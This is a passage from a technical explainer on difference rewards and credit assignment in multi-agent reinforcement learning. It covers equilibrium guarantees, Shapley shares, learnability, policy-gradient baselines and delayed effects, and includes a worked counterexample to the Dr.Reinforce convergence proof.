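The higher guarantee also fails if even one agent cannot observe another's choice. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that in that case no reward that each agent calculates from the resources it uses can guarantee more than half in coverage problems. Difference rewards, calculated from the teammates each agent can observe, still guarantee half if at least one agent in every pair can observe the other. The result covers only equilibria in which agents do not randomise, and some patterns of observation leave a game without one. The guarantee falls as more agents are unable to observe any teammate.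 If three agents in a team of ten can observe nobody and the others can observe everyone, it is a quarter, and again no other reward does better.

The guarantee for difference rewards also takes effect quickly. Konda and colleagues studied agents that start with no resources and take turns choosing best replies. With difference rewards, the 50% guarantee holds once every agent has chosen once. Gairing's reward has no guarantee at that point, because its 63% guarantee applies only at equilibrium. Over all problems with diminishing returns, no reward can guarantee more than half after any fixed number of rounds. In 100 simulated problems with 20 agents, scores hardly changed after two rounds, and the rewards differed much less on average than the worst-case guarantees might suggest.

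### Equal shares and the Shapley value

Difference rewards usually do not add up to G. When both cameras watch room B, the team scores 1.1 but each difference reward is zero. With increasing returns, the sum exceeds G. If two robots lift a crate worth 100 and neither can lift it alone, each receives a difference reward of 100, for a total of 200.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives agents shares that always sum to G. It credits each agent with the rise in G when that agent joins the team, averaged over every possible order of joining. The rises in any one order sum to G, so the averages do too. A difference reward that compares G with and without the agent equals the rise when that agent joins last. Under the Shapley value, each robot gets 50 for the crate, and each camera in room B gets 0.55.

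Computing the Shapley value generally requires the score of every team that could form as agents join one at a time. Twenty agents can form more than a million different teams, whereas computing their difference rewards takes only 21 evaluations of G. The Shapley value is easy to compute in resource problems where each resource's value depends only on how many agents use it. Each agent then receives an equal share of the value of each resource it uses, and needs to know only how many others are using the same resources.

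With equal shares, these problems are still potential games, so the agents can find an equilibrium by taking turns, but the potential is no longer G. In a coverage problem, the potential includes a room's full value for the first camera covering it, half for the second and one third for the third. Raising this potential may lead the agents away from the best G, as equal shares did in the bar game.

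Neither equal shares nor difference rewards have the better guarantee in every problem. When Paccagnan and Marden set the vehicles' hit probability at 0.8, the guarantee was 0.568 for equal shares and 0.556 for difference rewards, while a reward designed to improve the guarantee reached 0.688. With increasing returns, equal shares have the best possible guarantee, though it can be very poor. If a resource's value grows with the square of the number of agents on it, their formula gives a team of 20 a guarantee of 1/20 under equal shares and 1/39 under difference rewards.

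### When the rewards are money

For programmed agents, it hardly matters whether rewards add up to G, because nobody has to pay them. In the first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) argue that "budget balance", the requirement that rewards add up to G, makes sense for sharing real costs but has little bearing on the design of artificial agents. A company that paid its staff difference rewards in cash would owe 200 for the crate worth 100. With diminishing returns, it would owe no more than G, but people whose work overlapped could be paid nothing.

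*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) adapts difference rewards to a platform with a fixed budget. Creators decide whether to contribute, and the platform does not know what contributing costs them. Each contributor receives a fraction of the budget equal to their marginal contribution divided by the total value of all contributions. If that value has diminishing returns, the payments never add up to more than the budget.

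Dividing by total value means the payment is no longer an exact difference reward, and creators also weigh their own costs. But if every creator's cost is below the budget, a different potential function rises whenever a creator gains by joining or leaving, so an equilibrium always exists. If no creator's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, every equilibrium gives the platform at least 47% of the value it could have bought if it had known the costs. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no deterministic payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half of that value. They also construct a case in which payments based on the Shapley value leave no equilibrium where every creator chooses without randomizing.

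Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, a standard tool of auction theory, resemble difference rewards but use a different counterfactual. People report what each outcome is worth to them, and an organiser picks the outcome with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss their presence causes the others. To calculate that loss, the organiser finds the outcome that would be best for the others if that person were absent, whereas a difference reward keeps the others' actions fixed.

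Suppose Ann bids 10 for a painting and Ben bids 7. Ann wins, but Ben would have won without her, so she pays 7 and gains 3. If the organiser removed Ann and left everything else unchanged, Ben would still have nothing. Ann would seem to have taken nothing from him, so she would pay nothing.

That would encourage dishonest bids. If the painting were worth only 5 to Ann, she could still win it for free by bidding 10. The alignment proof fails here because Ann's bid determines what Ben receives, so the "unchanged" part of the outcome depends on Ann's own action. Recomputing the best outcome for the others without Ann removes this dependence, but the organiser must then solve a separate optimisation problem for each person. Anagnostides and colleagues consider such schemes often impractical on a large scale.

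### From equilibrium to learning

A guarantee about equilibria is useful only if agents reach one in reasonable time. Konda and colleagues note that the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but it is often much smaller. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100 network nodes choosing which files to store, under equal shares and under Gairing's reward, and no run they report needed more than eleven rounds of best replies. Agents that all adjust at once may also fail to settle, like the cameras that kept swapping rooms. Piliouras and colleagues prove that, in some large congestion games with a single equilibrium, agents that react too strongly to each round's delays oscillate or behave chaotically.

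The price of anarchy can also be too pessimistic, because it counts equilibria that learners would rarely reach. Piliouras and colleagues show that the worst equilibria in textbook examples of congestion are unstable, so gradual learning moves agents away from them. The cameras' trap is similar. If both cameras start by choosing at random, camera 1 earns 1 on average in room A and 0.55 in room B, while camera 2 earns 0.55 in room B and 0.1 in room C, so both learn towards the best outcome. Camera 1 comes to prefer room B only if camera 2 watches that room less than one time in eleven.

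The price of anarchy depends on where the designer sets the zero point of G. Adding 10 to G for every joint action would raise the cameras' ratio from 0.57 to 0.93 without changing their choices.

All these calculations also assume that a camera can compare its true average rewards. A real learner can only estimate them, while its teammates' exploration adds noise.

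## Proofs about noise: why an agent can see its own effect

Suppose 100 agents each add either 0 or 1 to G, choosing at random with equal odds because they are still exploring. Switching one agent's choice changes G by 1, but the sum of the other 99 choices has a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 99 × ¼).

With the shared reward, the true gap between the agent's two actions is 1. After n trials of each action, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 5 × √(2/n). The agent therefore needs about 200 trials of each action for the gap to equal two standard errors. In a team of N agents, it needs about 2(N − 1) trials of each.

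If the agent instead receives a difference reward with 0 as the comparison action, the other 99 agents add the same amount to both scores, and that amount cancels. The agent receives 1 for adding 1 and 0 for adding 0, whatever its teammates do, so one trial of each action is enough to tell which is better.

### What the subtraction removes

This game is unusually kind to the difference reward because no agent's effect depends on any other agent. In general, G has three parts:

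G(a) = A(aᵢ) + B(a₋ᵢ) + C(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

A depends only on agent i's action and B only on the other agents' actions. C is the interaction, the extent to which the effect of agent i's action depends on what the others do. Subtracting the score with the comparison action gives

Dᵢ(a) = A(aᵢ) − A(cᵢ) + C(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − C(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

B has gone completely, however large it was. The interaction remains, and the other agents' choices still reach the reward through it.

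The 100 agents now form groups of equal size, and a group scores only if every member picks 1. A successful pair scores 2 points, a group of five 16 and a group of ten 512, so one agent's choice still moves G by 1 on average. The table shows how many trials of each action an agent needs before the gap reaches two standard errors.

| Group size | Shared reward | Difference reward, comparison action 0 | Aristocrat utility |
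|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 298 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,238 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 20,458 | 2,044 | 1,022 |

The difference reward removes the noise from other groups but not from the agent's own group. It cuts the number of trials by a factor of 75 with pairs, 21 with groups of five and 10 with groups of ten. If all 100 agents form one group, comparison action 0 brings no gain, because the team scores nothing without the agent. The subtracted score is then always zero, and the difference reward equals G.

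Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, proves a general result of this kind for large systems. He splits G into a part the agent can affect and a part it cannot. When the second part varies far more than the first, the difference reward is far easier to learn from than G. One of his examples is a spin glass, a physics model of a magnet in which each particle points up or down and interacts with some of the others. If there are 1,000 particles with six partners each, G contains 3,000 interactions, but a particle's difference reward contains only its own six.

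### Intelligence and the central equation

Wolpert and Tumer wanted to relate the choice of reward to the final G without modelling any particular learning algorithm. They defined an agent's "intelligence" as the fraction of its possible actions that would have earned it no more than the action it took, with the other agents' actions fixed. An intelligence of 1 means the agent could not have done better, and if every agent has an intelligence of 1, the team is at a Nash equilibrium.

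A move's intelligence depends on which score is used to rank the moves. The bar-game player can stay on a night with two others, join one of five nights with three, or join the crowd. Joining the crowd has an intelligence of 6/7 when the moves are ranked by G, since only staying is better, but 1/7 when they are ranked by the equal share, since all six alternatives are better.

Let s stand for everything the designer sets, including the rewards. Let ε_g be the list of all the agents' intelligences by their own rewards, and ε_G the same list by G. Wolpert and Tumer's "central equation" is

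P(G | s) = ∫ P(G | ε_G, s) [ ∫ P(ε_G | ε_g, s) P(ε_g | s) dε_g ] dε_G

The left side is the probability of each possible team score, given the design. On the right are three factors, each with its own field of research:

- P(ε_g | s) describes how well the agents choose by their own rewards. This is a problem of machine learning, and noise makes it harder.
- P(ε_G | ε_g, s) describes whether choices that are good by the agents' own rewards are also good by G. Economists study this question as incentive design. With an aligned reward, the two lists of intelligences are identical.
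- P(G | ε_G, s) describes how high G is when no agent could improve it much by acting alone. It is poor when the team tends to get stuck, as the two cameras did with half the best score. Wolpert and colleagues address it by building the learners into simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a dead end.

The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for every design and predicts nothing by itself, but it separates the ways a design can fail. A difference reward improves on the shared reward mainly through the learning factor, P(ε_g | s).

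### Opacity and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer (2001) measured noise by a reward's "opacity", which is defined using the joint action that occurred and a second one drawn at random. The first quantity is how much the reward changes when only the other agents switch to their actions in the second draw. The second is how much it changes when only agent i switches. Opacity is the first change divided by the second, averaged over random draws.

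In the game with 100 independent agents, redrawing the choices of 99 agents changes G by 5.6 on average, while switching the remaining agent's choice changes it by 1. The shared reward therefore has an opacity of about 5.6 for that agent, counting only draws in which its own action changes, and the difference reward has an opacity of zero.

Wolpert and Tumer link opacity to performance with a bound. An agent's expected intelligence is at most 1 − K, where K is no larger than the expected opacity. When opacity is close to zero, this ceiling is close to 1, though the agent may still fall well below it. High opacity does not prove that the ceiling is low. Wolpert and Tumer say the bound is usually tight in practice.

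By 2003 they had turned the measure over and based it on variances. Tumer and Wolpert define the learnability of a reward, for a given pair of actions, as

Λ = |gap between the average rewards of the two actions| / √(average variance of the reward with the agent's action fixed)

In the game with independent agents, Λ is 1/4.97, or about 0.2, for the shared reward and infinite for the difference reward. The trial counts in the table are 8/Λ², so doubling the learnability cuts the number of trials to a quarter. (In the full definition, the averages and variances also reflect the chance variation in the data the agent has learned from.)

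An aligned reward usually cannot have infinite learnability. Suppose a camera should watch whichever of two rooms its teammate is not watching. An aligned reward must reverse its ranking of the rooms when the teammate switches rooms, so the reward for at least one room must depend on the teammate. That dependence is noise to a camera that does not know where its teammate is looking.

Wolpert and Tumer caution that a learnability value means little on its own. It is useful for choosing between rewards, but it leaves out other things that affect how well an agent learns.

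### Why the aristocrat utility has the least noise

Every reward of the form G − F(a₋ᵢ) is aligned, so a designer can look for the F that maximizes learnability. If the other agents' actions have the same distribution whichever action agent i tries, F subtracts the same amount from the average reward of every action. The gaps between those averages don't change, so F can improve learnability only by reducing the variance of the reward.

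Write Ḡ(a₋ᵢ) for the average of G over agent i's own actions b, weighted by their probabilities p(b). The reward for action b is

G(a₋ᵢ, b) − F(a₋ᵢ) = [G(a₋ᵢ, b) − Ḡ(a₋ᵢ)] + [Ḡ(a₋ᵢ) − F(a₋ᵢ)]

The first bracket averages to zero over the agent's actions, whatever the others do. Its covariance with the second bracket therefore also averages to zero, which leaves

average variance = Σ p(b) · Var[G(a₋ᵢ, b) − Ḡ(a₋ᵢ)] + Var[Ḡ(a₋ᵢ) − F(a₋ᵢ)]

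F appears only in the last term, and that term is zero when F equals Ḡ. Subtracting Ḡ from G gives the aristocrat utility, so no other difference reward has higher learnability. Adding a constant to F does not change the learnability.

The last column of the table shows the gain. With comparison action 0, the reward for picking 1 carries all the noise from the agent's group and the reward for picking 0 carries none. Under the aristocrat utility, both rewards fluctuate half as much as the noisy one did. Each therefore has a quarter of the noisy reward's variance, so their variances add up to half of it, and the agent needs half as many trials. The aristocrat utility halves the number of trials even with all 100 agents in one group, where comparison action 0 did not reduce it.

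The result covers only rewards that subtract something from G, and Wolpert notes that a non-linear transformation of G might be more learnable. It also requires the weights in the average to match the weights the designer uses to measure the noise. The 2001 derivation, which minimises opacity instead of variance, holds only under approximations that Wolpert and Tumer describe as usually benign.

To get from the aristocrat utility to the uniform average action of the bar game, Wolpert and Tumer also had to replace learnability with a linear approximation and assume that an agent's actions don't affect what the other agents do later. The proof therefore supports the average action only to the extent that the approximation and the assumption are accurate.

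Wolpert then uses three premises about learning algorithms to argue from a learnable reward to an agent that learns well. He assumes that an agent chooses better when the rewards for its actions are easier to tell apart, that its data in effect reveal which reward it is learning from, and that a clearer reward also produces more useful data. He also assumes that changing the reward shifts or stretches the distribution of payoffs for each action without altering its shape. These assumptions are reasonable for most learners but unproven, and Wolpert warns that the aristocrat utility may do worse than the shared reward when they fail badly.

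A difference reward needs rescaling. In the game with independent agents, G is usually around 50, while the difference reward is never more than 1. Many simple learners have a "temperature", which sets how large a gap in estimated reward must be before it noticeably changes the odds of each action. A temperature that suits G can be so high for a difference reward that the agent keeps choosing almost at random. In the bar game, Wolpert and Tumer got the best results at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.2 with the shared reward, and between 0.01 and 0.02 with difference rewards.

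### The subtracted score as a baseline

Policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, give a more recent way to understand the same subtraction. Consider an agent that picks 1 with probability p, in a game that lasts one step. After each round it changes the log-odds of picking 1, ln(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to

reward × (1 − p) if it picked 1, or reward × (−p) if it picked 0

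Subtract a number b from the reward, where b does not depend on the agent's own choice. The average change to the update is

−b × [p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p)] = 0

This is why Foerster and colleagues could keep updating the average they subtracted without biasing the learner. Subtracting b may, however, make the individual updates vary much less. Researchers call b a baseline. It can depend on the other agents' actions, so the score that a difference reward subtracts can serve as one.

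*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) proves this for the aristocrat utility with any number of actions. The proof doesn't assume that the subtracted score is accurate, so if a designer estimates that score badly but still measures the real G, the error can make the updates noisier but cannot bias them.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, bound the extra variance that the other agents' exploration adds to an agent's update. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of how much each agent's choices change the score. Subtracting the average score over the agent's own actions, as the aristocrat utility does, reduces the noise from the others, but Kuba and colleagues show that it can still leave a large variance from the agent's own exploration.

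A different baseline deals with that as well. The theorem in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* gives the variance-minimising baseline as a weighted average of the reward. With the other agents' actions fixed, it becomes

b*(a₋ᵢ) = Σ p(b) · w(b) · G(a₋ᵢ, b) / Σ p(b) · w(b)

where w(b) is the square of the number that multiplies the reward after action b, (1 − p)² or p² in the example. (With more parameters, it is the squared length of the vector that multiplies the reward.) The aristocrat utility subtracts the same average without w.

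With two actions, w swaps the weights p and 1 − p, so the best baseline is (1 − p) times the score with action 1 plus p times the score with action 0. If the agent picks action 1 with probability p = 0.9, the aristocrat utility gives the score with action 1 a weight of 90%, while the best baseline gives it 10%.

The next table uses the same 100 independent agents, except that one has learned to pick 1 with probability 0.9. The other 99 still choose with equal odds. All six rewards produce the same average update, 0.09.

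| Reward | Update after picking 1 | Update after picking 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | varies | varies | 15.0 |
| Shared reward minus its overall average | varies | varies | 1.5 |
| Difference reward, comparison action 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Aristocrat utility | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Difference reward, comparison action 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| G minus the variance-minimising baseline | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

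Most of the improvement over the shared reward comes from subtracting any sensible baseline, even a constant. Removing the other agents' noise then cuts the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.27 or less. The aristocrat utility is one of the worst of the last four rewards, none of which contains noise from teammates. The agent rarely picks 0, but when it does, the learner multiplies the reward by 0.9 instead of 0.1. A good baseline therefore keeps the reward for this rare action close to zero, but the aristocrat utility keeps it far from zero.

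This is consistent with the proof that the aristocrat utility is the most learnable difference reward. That proof concerns the noise in the reward itself, which affects a learner that stores an average reward for each action. A policy-gradient learner multiplies the reward by a number that depends on the action, so it needs a different average as its baseline. The two baselines are equal when both actions are equally likely, as they often are at the start of training, and diverge as the agent comes to favor one action.

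### When the comparison adds noise

Subtracting a badly chosen score can make matters worse. With the agent's own action fixed, the variance of G − F is

Var(G) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(G, F)

The subtraction helps only if the subtracted score, F, rises and falls with the real score enough that their covariance is more than half the variance of F.

A designer can lose this covariance by rerunning the round instead of holding the other agents' actions fixed. Suppose the 99 others in the game with independent agents choose again for the comparison. Their new choices are independent of the old ones, so the variance doubles, and the agent needs about 400 trials of each action instead of 200. An unsuitable comparison action can also add avoidable noise. In the bar game, the all-ones action does this by involving the six nights the player did not choose.

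*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* proves a similar condition for policy gradients. The variance of the update falls if the subtracted score is closer to b* than zero is, measured by a weighted average of squared distances. This condition can easily fail for a pair of language models. Suppose a Thinker and a Solver earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On some hard problem, they succeed 30% of the time together, and the Solver succeeds 20% of the time alone. The designer computes the Thinker's reward by subtracting the result of one separate solo attempt by the Solver from the pair's score.

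The average squared reward largely determines the noise in the Thinker's updates here. It is 0.30 for the shared reward and 0.38 after the subtraction, so the difference reward is noisier. On an easier problem, where the pair succeeds 70% of the time and the Solver alone 60%, the subtraction lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.46. With a single solo attempt, the subtraction lowers the average only when the pair succeeds more than half the time. Averaging over many solo attempts removes most of the added randomness and would lower the average for the hard problem to about 0.22, but it requires running the Solver many more times.

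## Actions with lasting effects: what has to be held fixed over time

Most tasks last for many steps, and an agent's action at one step can change what its teammates can do later. For example, agents A and B form a team in a two-step episode. At step one, A either picks up a coin worth 1 to the team or opens a door. At step two, B goes through the door and collects 3 for the team if it is open, and earns nothing if it is shut. A's action at step two has no effect. The team's total is 1 if A takes the coin and 3 if A opens the door.

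If the one-step definition is applied at each step, with waiting as the comparison action, A's difference rewards for taking the coin are 1 and 0. If A opens the door instead, the first difference reward is 0, because opening the door earns nothing by itself. The second is also 0, because the team receives 3 at step two but would have received 3 even if A had waited at that step, since the door was already open. A's rewards add up to 1 for the coin and 0 for the door, so A learns to take the coin, even if it values future rewards as highly as present ones.

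Wolpert and Tumer describe a similar fault in data networks. Even if the routers choose paths that minimise the combined cost of all the traffic now in the network, the average cost over time can be higher than necessary, because current routing also affects later traffic.

### Clamping everything the action affects

Wolpert and Tumer's solution treats G as a function of a complete history, which lists the state of every part of the system at every time step. An agent's "effect set" at a given time contains every entry in that history that would change if the agent's state at that time changed and the consequences ran forward. The difference reward replaces all of these entries with fixed values:

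D = G(history) − G(history with the effect set clamped)

In the door example, A's effect set at step one contains A's action, the state of the door and whatever B does and collects at step two. Setting all of these to zero leaves a history in which nobody earns anything. D is therefore 1 for the coin and 3 for the door, matching the team's totals.

The one-step alignment proof still applies because A's choice cannot change anything in the clamped history. For this to hold, the same entries must be clamped whatever A chooses, including B's entries when A takes the coin and B stays outside. Wolpert and colleagues ensure this by combining the effect sets from all possible histories.

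As in the one-step case, the designer can make the substitution without simulating the episode again, but now needs a list of the entries to clamp.

An action's effect set can be hard to list, because teammates react to what an agent does and other agents react to them. The action also changes the rewards everyone learns from, and so how they behave in later episodes. Taken strictly, the effect set may cover most of the future, leaving little to cancel between the two scores. If 50 other agents work elsewhere in the building and never notice the door, their earnings appear in both scores and cancel. If all 50 change their plans when the door opens, they belong in A's effect set, and their noise stays in A's reward. If the set contains everything G depends on, D is just the shared reward minus a constant.

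Including too many entries in the set held fixed reduces learnability but preserves alignment, while leaving out one that matters can destroy alignment. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes left out entries they knew the agent affected, when they expected the gain in learnability to outweigh a small effect on G.

For packet routing, they had to guess what each agent's decisions affected. They ignored any effect that passed through other routers' learning or observations of the network. Traffic entered their simulated network in waves, and they clamped all traffic in the same wave with the same destination. This included decisions made earlier in the wave and traffic at distant routers that the agent had hardly affected. Narrowing the set would have required working out where packets might have gone after a different decision. They call their estimate "clearly rather poor", but point out that such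 errors partly correct themselves. If a designer mistakenly believes that two agents affect each other and gives them the same reward, each learns from a reward that the other influences, so they do come to affect each other.

The bar game was easier because a player's choice mainly affects that player's own later choices, so Wolpert and colleagues clamped only that player's actions.

Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate delayed effects from data. In their simulated battles, an agent's move immediately changes its own side's positions, and the opponents then respond to those positions. The method can use a learned model to swap one agent's action for another and record which parts of the next state change. It then estimates how strongly each changed part influences the opponents' next response,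 and uses the result to weight a bonus for the agents. Because the method adds a bonus instead of clamping an effect set, Wolpert and Tumer's theorem does not guarantee that its rewards are aligned.

### Removing an agent's whole path

*Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) applied the idea to agents that collect tokens on a grid. Each token is worth between 0 and 1 and disappears for the rest of the episode when an agent reaches it. G is the total value collected in an episode. To compute an agent's difference reward, the program deletes the agent's entire path, leaves its teammates' paths unchanged and recalculates G. The agent gets credit only for tokens that no teammate's path would have reached.

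It is hard to tell which moves were good from a single reward at the end of an episode, so Tumer and Agogino divide that reward among the steps. The reward at each step is the change in the whole-path difference since the previous step, so the rewards add up exactly to the difference for the full episode.

Their example has two agents, two steps and two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 1 is heading for the 10 and will reach it at step two. Agent 2 can take the 10 at step one or go the other way and reach the 5 at step two. If it takes the 10, its first reward is 10. Agent 1 then arrives at an empty square at step two, and the team earns nothing. With agent 2's path deleted, agent 1 would have collected 10 at that step, so agent 2's second reward is 0 − 10 = −10 and its total is 0. Going the other way earns agent 2 a total of 5, so it leaves the 10 to agent 1 and the team collects 15.

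Separate one-step differences would leave out the penalty. Once the 10 is gone, replacing agent 2's second move cannot bring it back, so grabbing the token would earn agent 2 a total of 10. These rewards equal the selfish ones in this example, and the team would end up with 10.

The main experiments used 40 agents on a 20-by-20 grid and 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid. In one layout, the most valuable tokens were in a corner. Agents with the selfish reward all headed there and did worse than agents moving at random. Agents with the shared reward learned slowly. The difference reward that removed the agent's path worked very well, and the one that compared the path with an average action brought 40 agents close to the best possible score. As the team grew from 10 to 100 agents, performance fell rapidly under the shared reward but hardly changed under the difference rewards. Another layout had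 moderately valuable tokens around the best ones. Selfish agents did better there because those heading for the best tokens also picked up other useful ones, while agents with the shared reward did not learn to walk in the right direction in the time allowed. Tumer and Agogino designed these layouts, but the difference rewards also did well when the tokens were scattered at random.

The aristocrat utility was impractical at this length because an agent with four possible moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or more than a million, sequences to average over. Tumer and Agogino averaged over only the latest move, which worked no better than removing the agent's path. Their average-action reward performed best, even though it used the same shortcut and so lacked the fixed comparison that the alignment proof requires. Its comparison starts from wherever the agent's earlier moves have taken it.

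In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert ran a smaller version with ten agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Removing the agent's path and averaging over its latest move both gave nearly optimal results.

Deleting one path is enough on this grid because each agent observes only its own position, so during an episode its teammates can react to it only through what they learn from their rewards. In the door example, B reacts to A. If the designer deletes A's path but keeps B's recorded trip through the door, the subtracted score still includes B's 3, and opening the door is again worth 0.

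### The convergence proof for Dr.Reinforce

One-step differences are nevertheless common, because they need only the reward formula and the current state. Castellini and colleagues introduced Dr.Reinforce, a policy-gradient algorithm that uses them. It computes the aristocrat utility at every step and scores an action by the sum of these values from that step onwards.

The 2020 preprint states that this sum gives the same average update as the team's own return, which is the sum of its rewards from that step onwards. It concludes that the agents converge to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small adjustment can improve. The argument extends the one-step baseline proof, which allows a learner to subtract anything that does not depend on its current action. Here the subtracted quantity is

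B = Σₖ γᵏ Σ_c π(c | sₜ₊ₖ) · R(sₜ₊ₖ, a₋ᵢ,ₜ₊ₖ, c)

where R is the team's reward for one step, s is the state, π is the agent's policy and γ is a discount on later rewards. The sum over k starts at zero. The k = 0 term depends only on the current state and the teammates' current actions, so it is harmless. The later terms contain later states, which the agent's current action helps to determine. The proof treats all of B as independent of that action.

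The door example shows that this matters. Suppose A opens the door with probability p and later rewards are not discounted. The average subtracted at step one is 1 − p. At step two, A does not influence the reward, so the average equals the reward itself, which is 3 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut.

| | A takes the coin | A opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Team's return | 1 | 3 |
| Subtracted quantity B | 1 − p | 4 − p |
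| Dr.Reinforce's return | p | p − 1 |

The average update to A's log-odds of opening the door is p(1 − p) times the difference between the return from opening it and the return from not opening it. The update is +2p(1 − p) with the team's return but −p(1 − p) with Dr.Reinforce's. Under Dr.Reinforce, A therefore opens the door less and less often, although the team's expected total, 1 + 2p, rises with p, and A's policy converges towards the worst one possible. The theorem is false as stated, and so is its extension to a learned reward function, which relies on the same step.

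The journal version, published in *Neural Computing and Applications* in 2022, keeps the claim. Castellini and colleagues now write out the probability of each later state, including the probability of the next state given the current joint action. They then move the sum over the agent's current action past this next-state probability, even though the probability depends on that action. In a new section on agents that see only part of the state, they concede that the subtracted quantity generally biases the update, because an agent's later observations depend on its earlier actions. Later states also depend on the agent's earlier actions when every agent sees the full state.

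They suggest three repairs for the case of partial observation. Two change the probabilities used in the average but still evaluate the reward in later states, so they still subtract 3 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut. The third, potential-based reward shaping, works. The designer gives each state a number, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the team's reward at every step. If the final potential is zero and there is no discounting, these additions sum to minus the starting potential, which the agent cannot change. Suppose a state's potential is what the team would earn there without A, which is 3 with the door open and 0 otherwise. Opening the door then earns 0 + 3 at step one and 3 − 3 at step two. The total is still 3, but the credit arrives when A opens the door.

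In *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) divide the team's reward among time steps and agents in a way equivalent to such shaping. They object that earlier methods of dividing the reward preserve the best policy only if a learned model is accurate.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a general rule that a learner may use information from the future in what it subtracts if, given the current state, that information is independent of the current action. In their example, Alice plays football badly but wins because of a strong teammate, Megan. Alice discovers Megan's skill only during the game, but she can subtract its effect because she did not cause it. Whether the door is open fails this test. Mesnard and colleagues also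 derive a correction for information that does depend on the action, but it requires that the information not rule out any action the agent could have taken, and an open door rules out the coin.

To repair Dr.Reinforce in line with this rule, the learner can subtract only the current step's average and keep all later rewards in full. A's returns are then p for the coin and 2 + p for the door, which restores the correct gap of 2. However, noise from teammates' later actions no longer cancels.

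### When one-step differences are safe

One-step differences are aligned over a whole episode if the sum of the subtracted scores does not depend on the agent's own actions. This is true when an episode lasts one step, or when each step starts afresh, as each week does in the bar game. It is also true when an agent's earlier actions change only its own later opportunities and the comparison removes the agent completely, including its position. For example, a rover that walks to a rock no teammate will visit correctly receives nothing on the way and the rock's full value on arrival.

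Standing still is a riskier comparison action. If a rover earns the team a point for every step it stays at a site, its one-step difference reward for staying is zero, because its actual action is the same as the comparison action.

Tumer and Agogino (2004) warn that rewards that lead agents to collaborate in one time step may lead them to collaborate poorly in later ones. In *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer found that a method designed to assign credit over time as well as between agents did significantly better on a traffic problem than one-step difference rewards. Castellini and colleagues suspect a similar problem on one StarCraft map, where agents may have made the best immediate hit and never discovered how to win.

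### Replaying to the end of the episode

A designer with a simulator can measure lasting effects directly by returning to the moment of the action, substituting the comparison action and running the episode to its end. The agent's credit for the action is the original episode's total reward minus the total from this second run. This credit already includes the later consequences, so the learner should not add the differences from later steps.

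The designer has to decide whether the teammates in the replay repeat their recorded actions or follow the same policies and respond to the new situation. For example, suppose B has another job worth 2.5 that it does at step two whenever the door is shut. The coin is now the better choice for the team, with a total of 3.5 against 3.

| | A takes the coin | A opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Team's total | 3.5 | 3 |
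| Replay with B's recorded action | 2.5 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | 3 |
| Replay with B's policy | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 1 | 0.5 |

If A opened the door, B walked through it. When the replay shuts the door but repeats B's recorded action, B walks into the door and earns nothing. A then gets credit for preventing a mistake B would not have made, and learns to open the door. If B instead follows its policy in the replay, it finds the door shut and does its other job. The subtracted score is then 2.5 whichever action A took, so the reward is aligned.

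The agent's own later actions need the same treatment, since its recorded moves were also responses to what it had done.

As in the wildfire simulator, both runs should share the same chance events. The safest way to ensure this is to tie each random draw to a particular event, such as the wind at step five. If the program instead takes the next number from a list, then once one run uses an extra number, later events get different numbers in the two runs.

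Foerster and colleagues avoid replay by training a critic to predict the team's total future reward after each joint action. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the calculation, in which the agent's current action varies, its teammates' current actions stay fixed, and everyone follows their policies afterwards. In the original example, an accurate critic would predict 1 for the coin and 3 for the door, so subtracting the average prediction from each preserves the correct gap between them. Mesnard and colleagues distinguish this kind of prediction, which is about what would happen on average, from a counterfactual about what would have happened in a particular episode. Only the counterfactual keeps chance events the same for both actions being compared. The critic doesn't need a simulator that can return to earlier moments, but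 its predictions may be wrong.

Replay takes a lot of computation because every action needs its own run to the end of the episode. For eight agents and 100 steps, one-step comparisons take 800 extra simulated steps, while full replays take 8 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 40,400. Removing each agent once for the entire episode takes only 800, but it gives one number per agent and does not show which action was responsible. Stopping each replay after ten steps keeps the total below 8,000, but an agent then gets no credit for opening a door that a teammate uses eleven steps later.

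## Experiments in small games and packet routing

The NASA group first tested the difference reward on small problems with a known formula for G. The bar game gives the cleanest comparison because only the reward changed. The effects of the reward and the learner are harder to separate in the routing experiments.

### The bar game with 168 players

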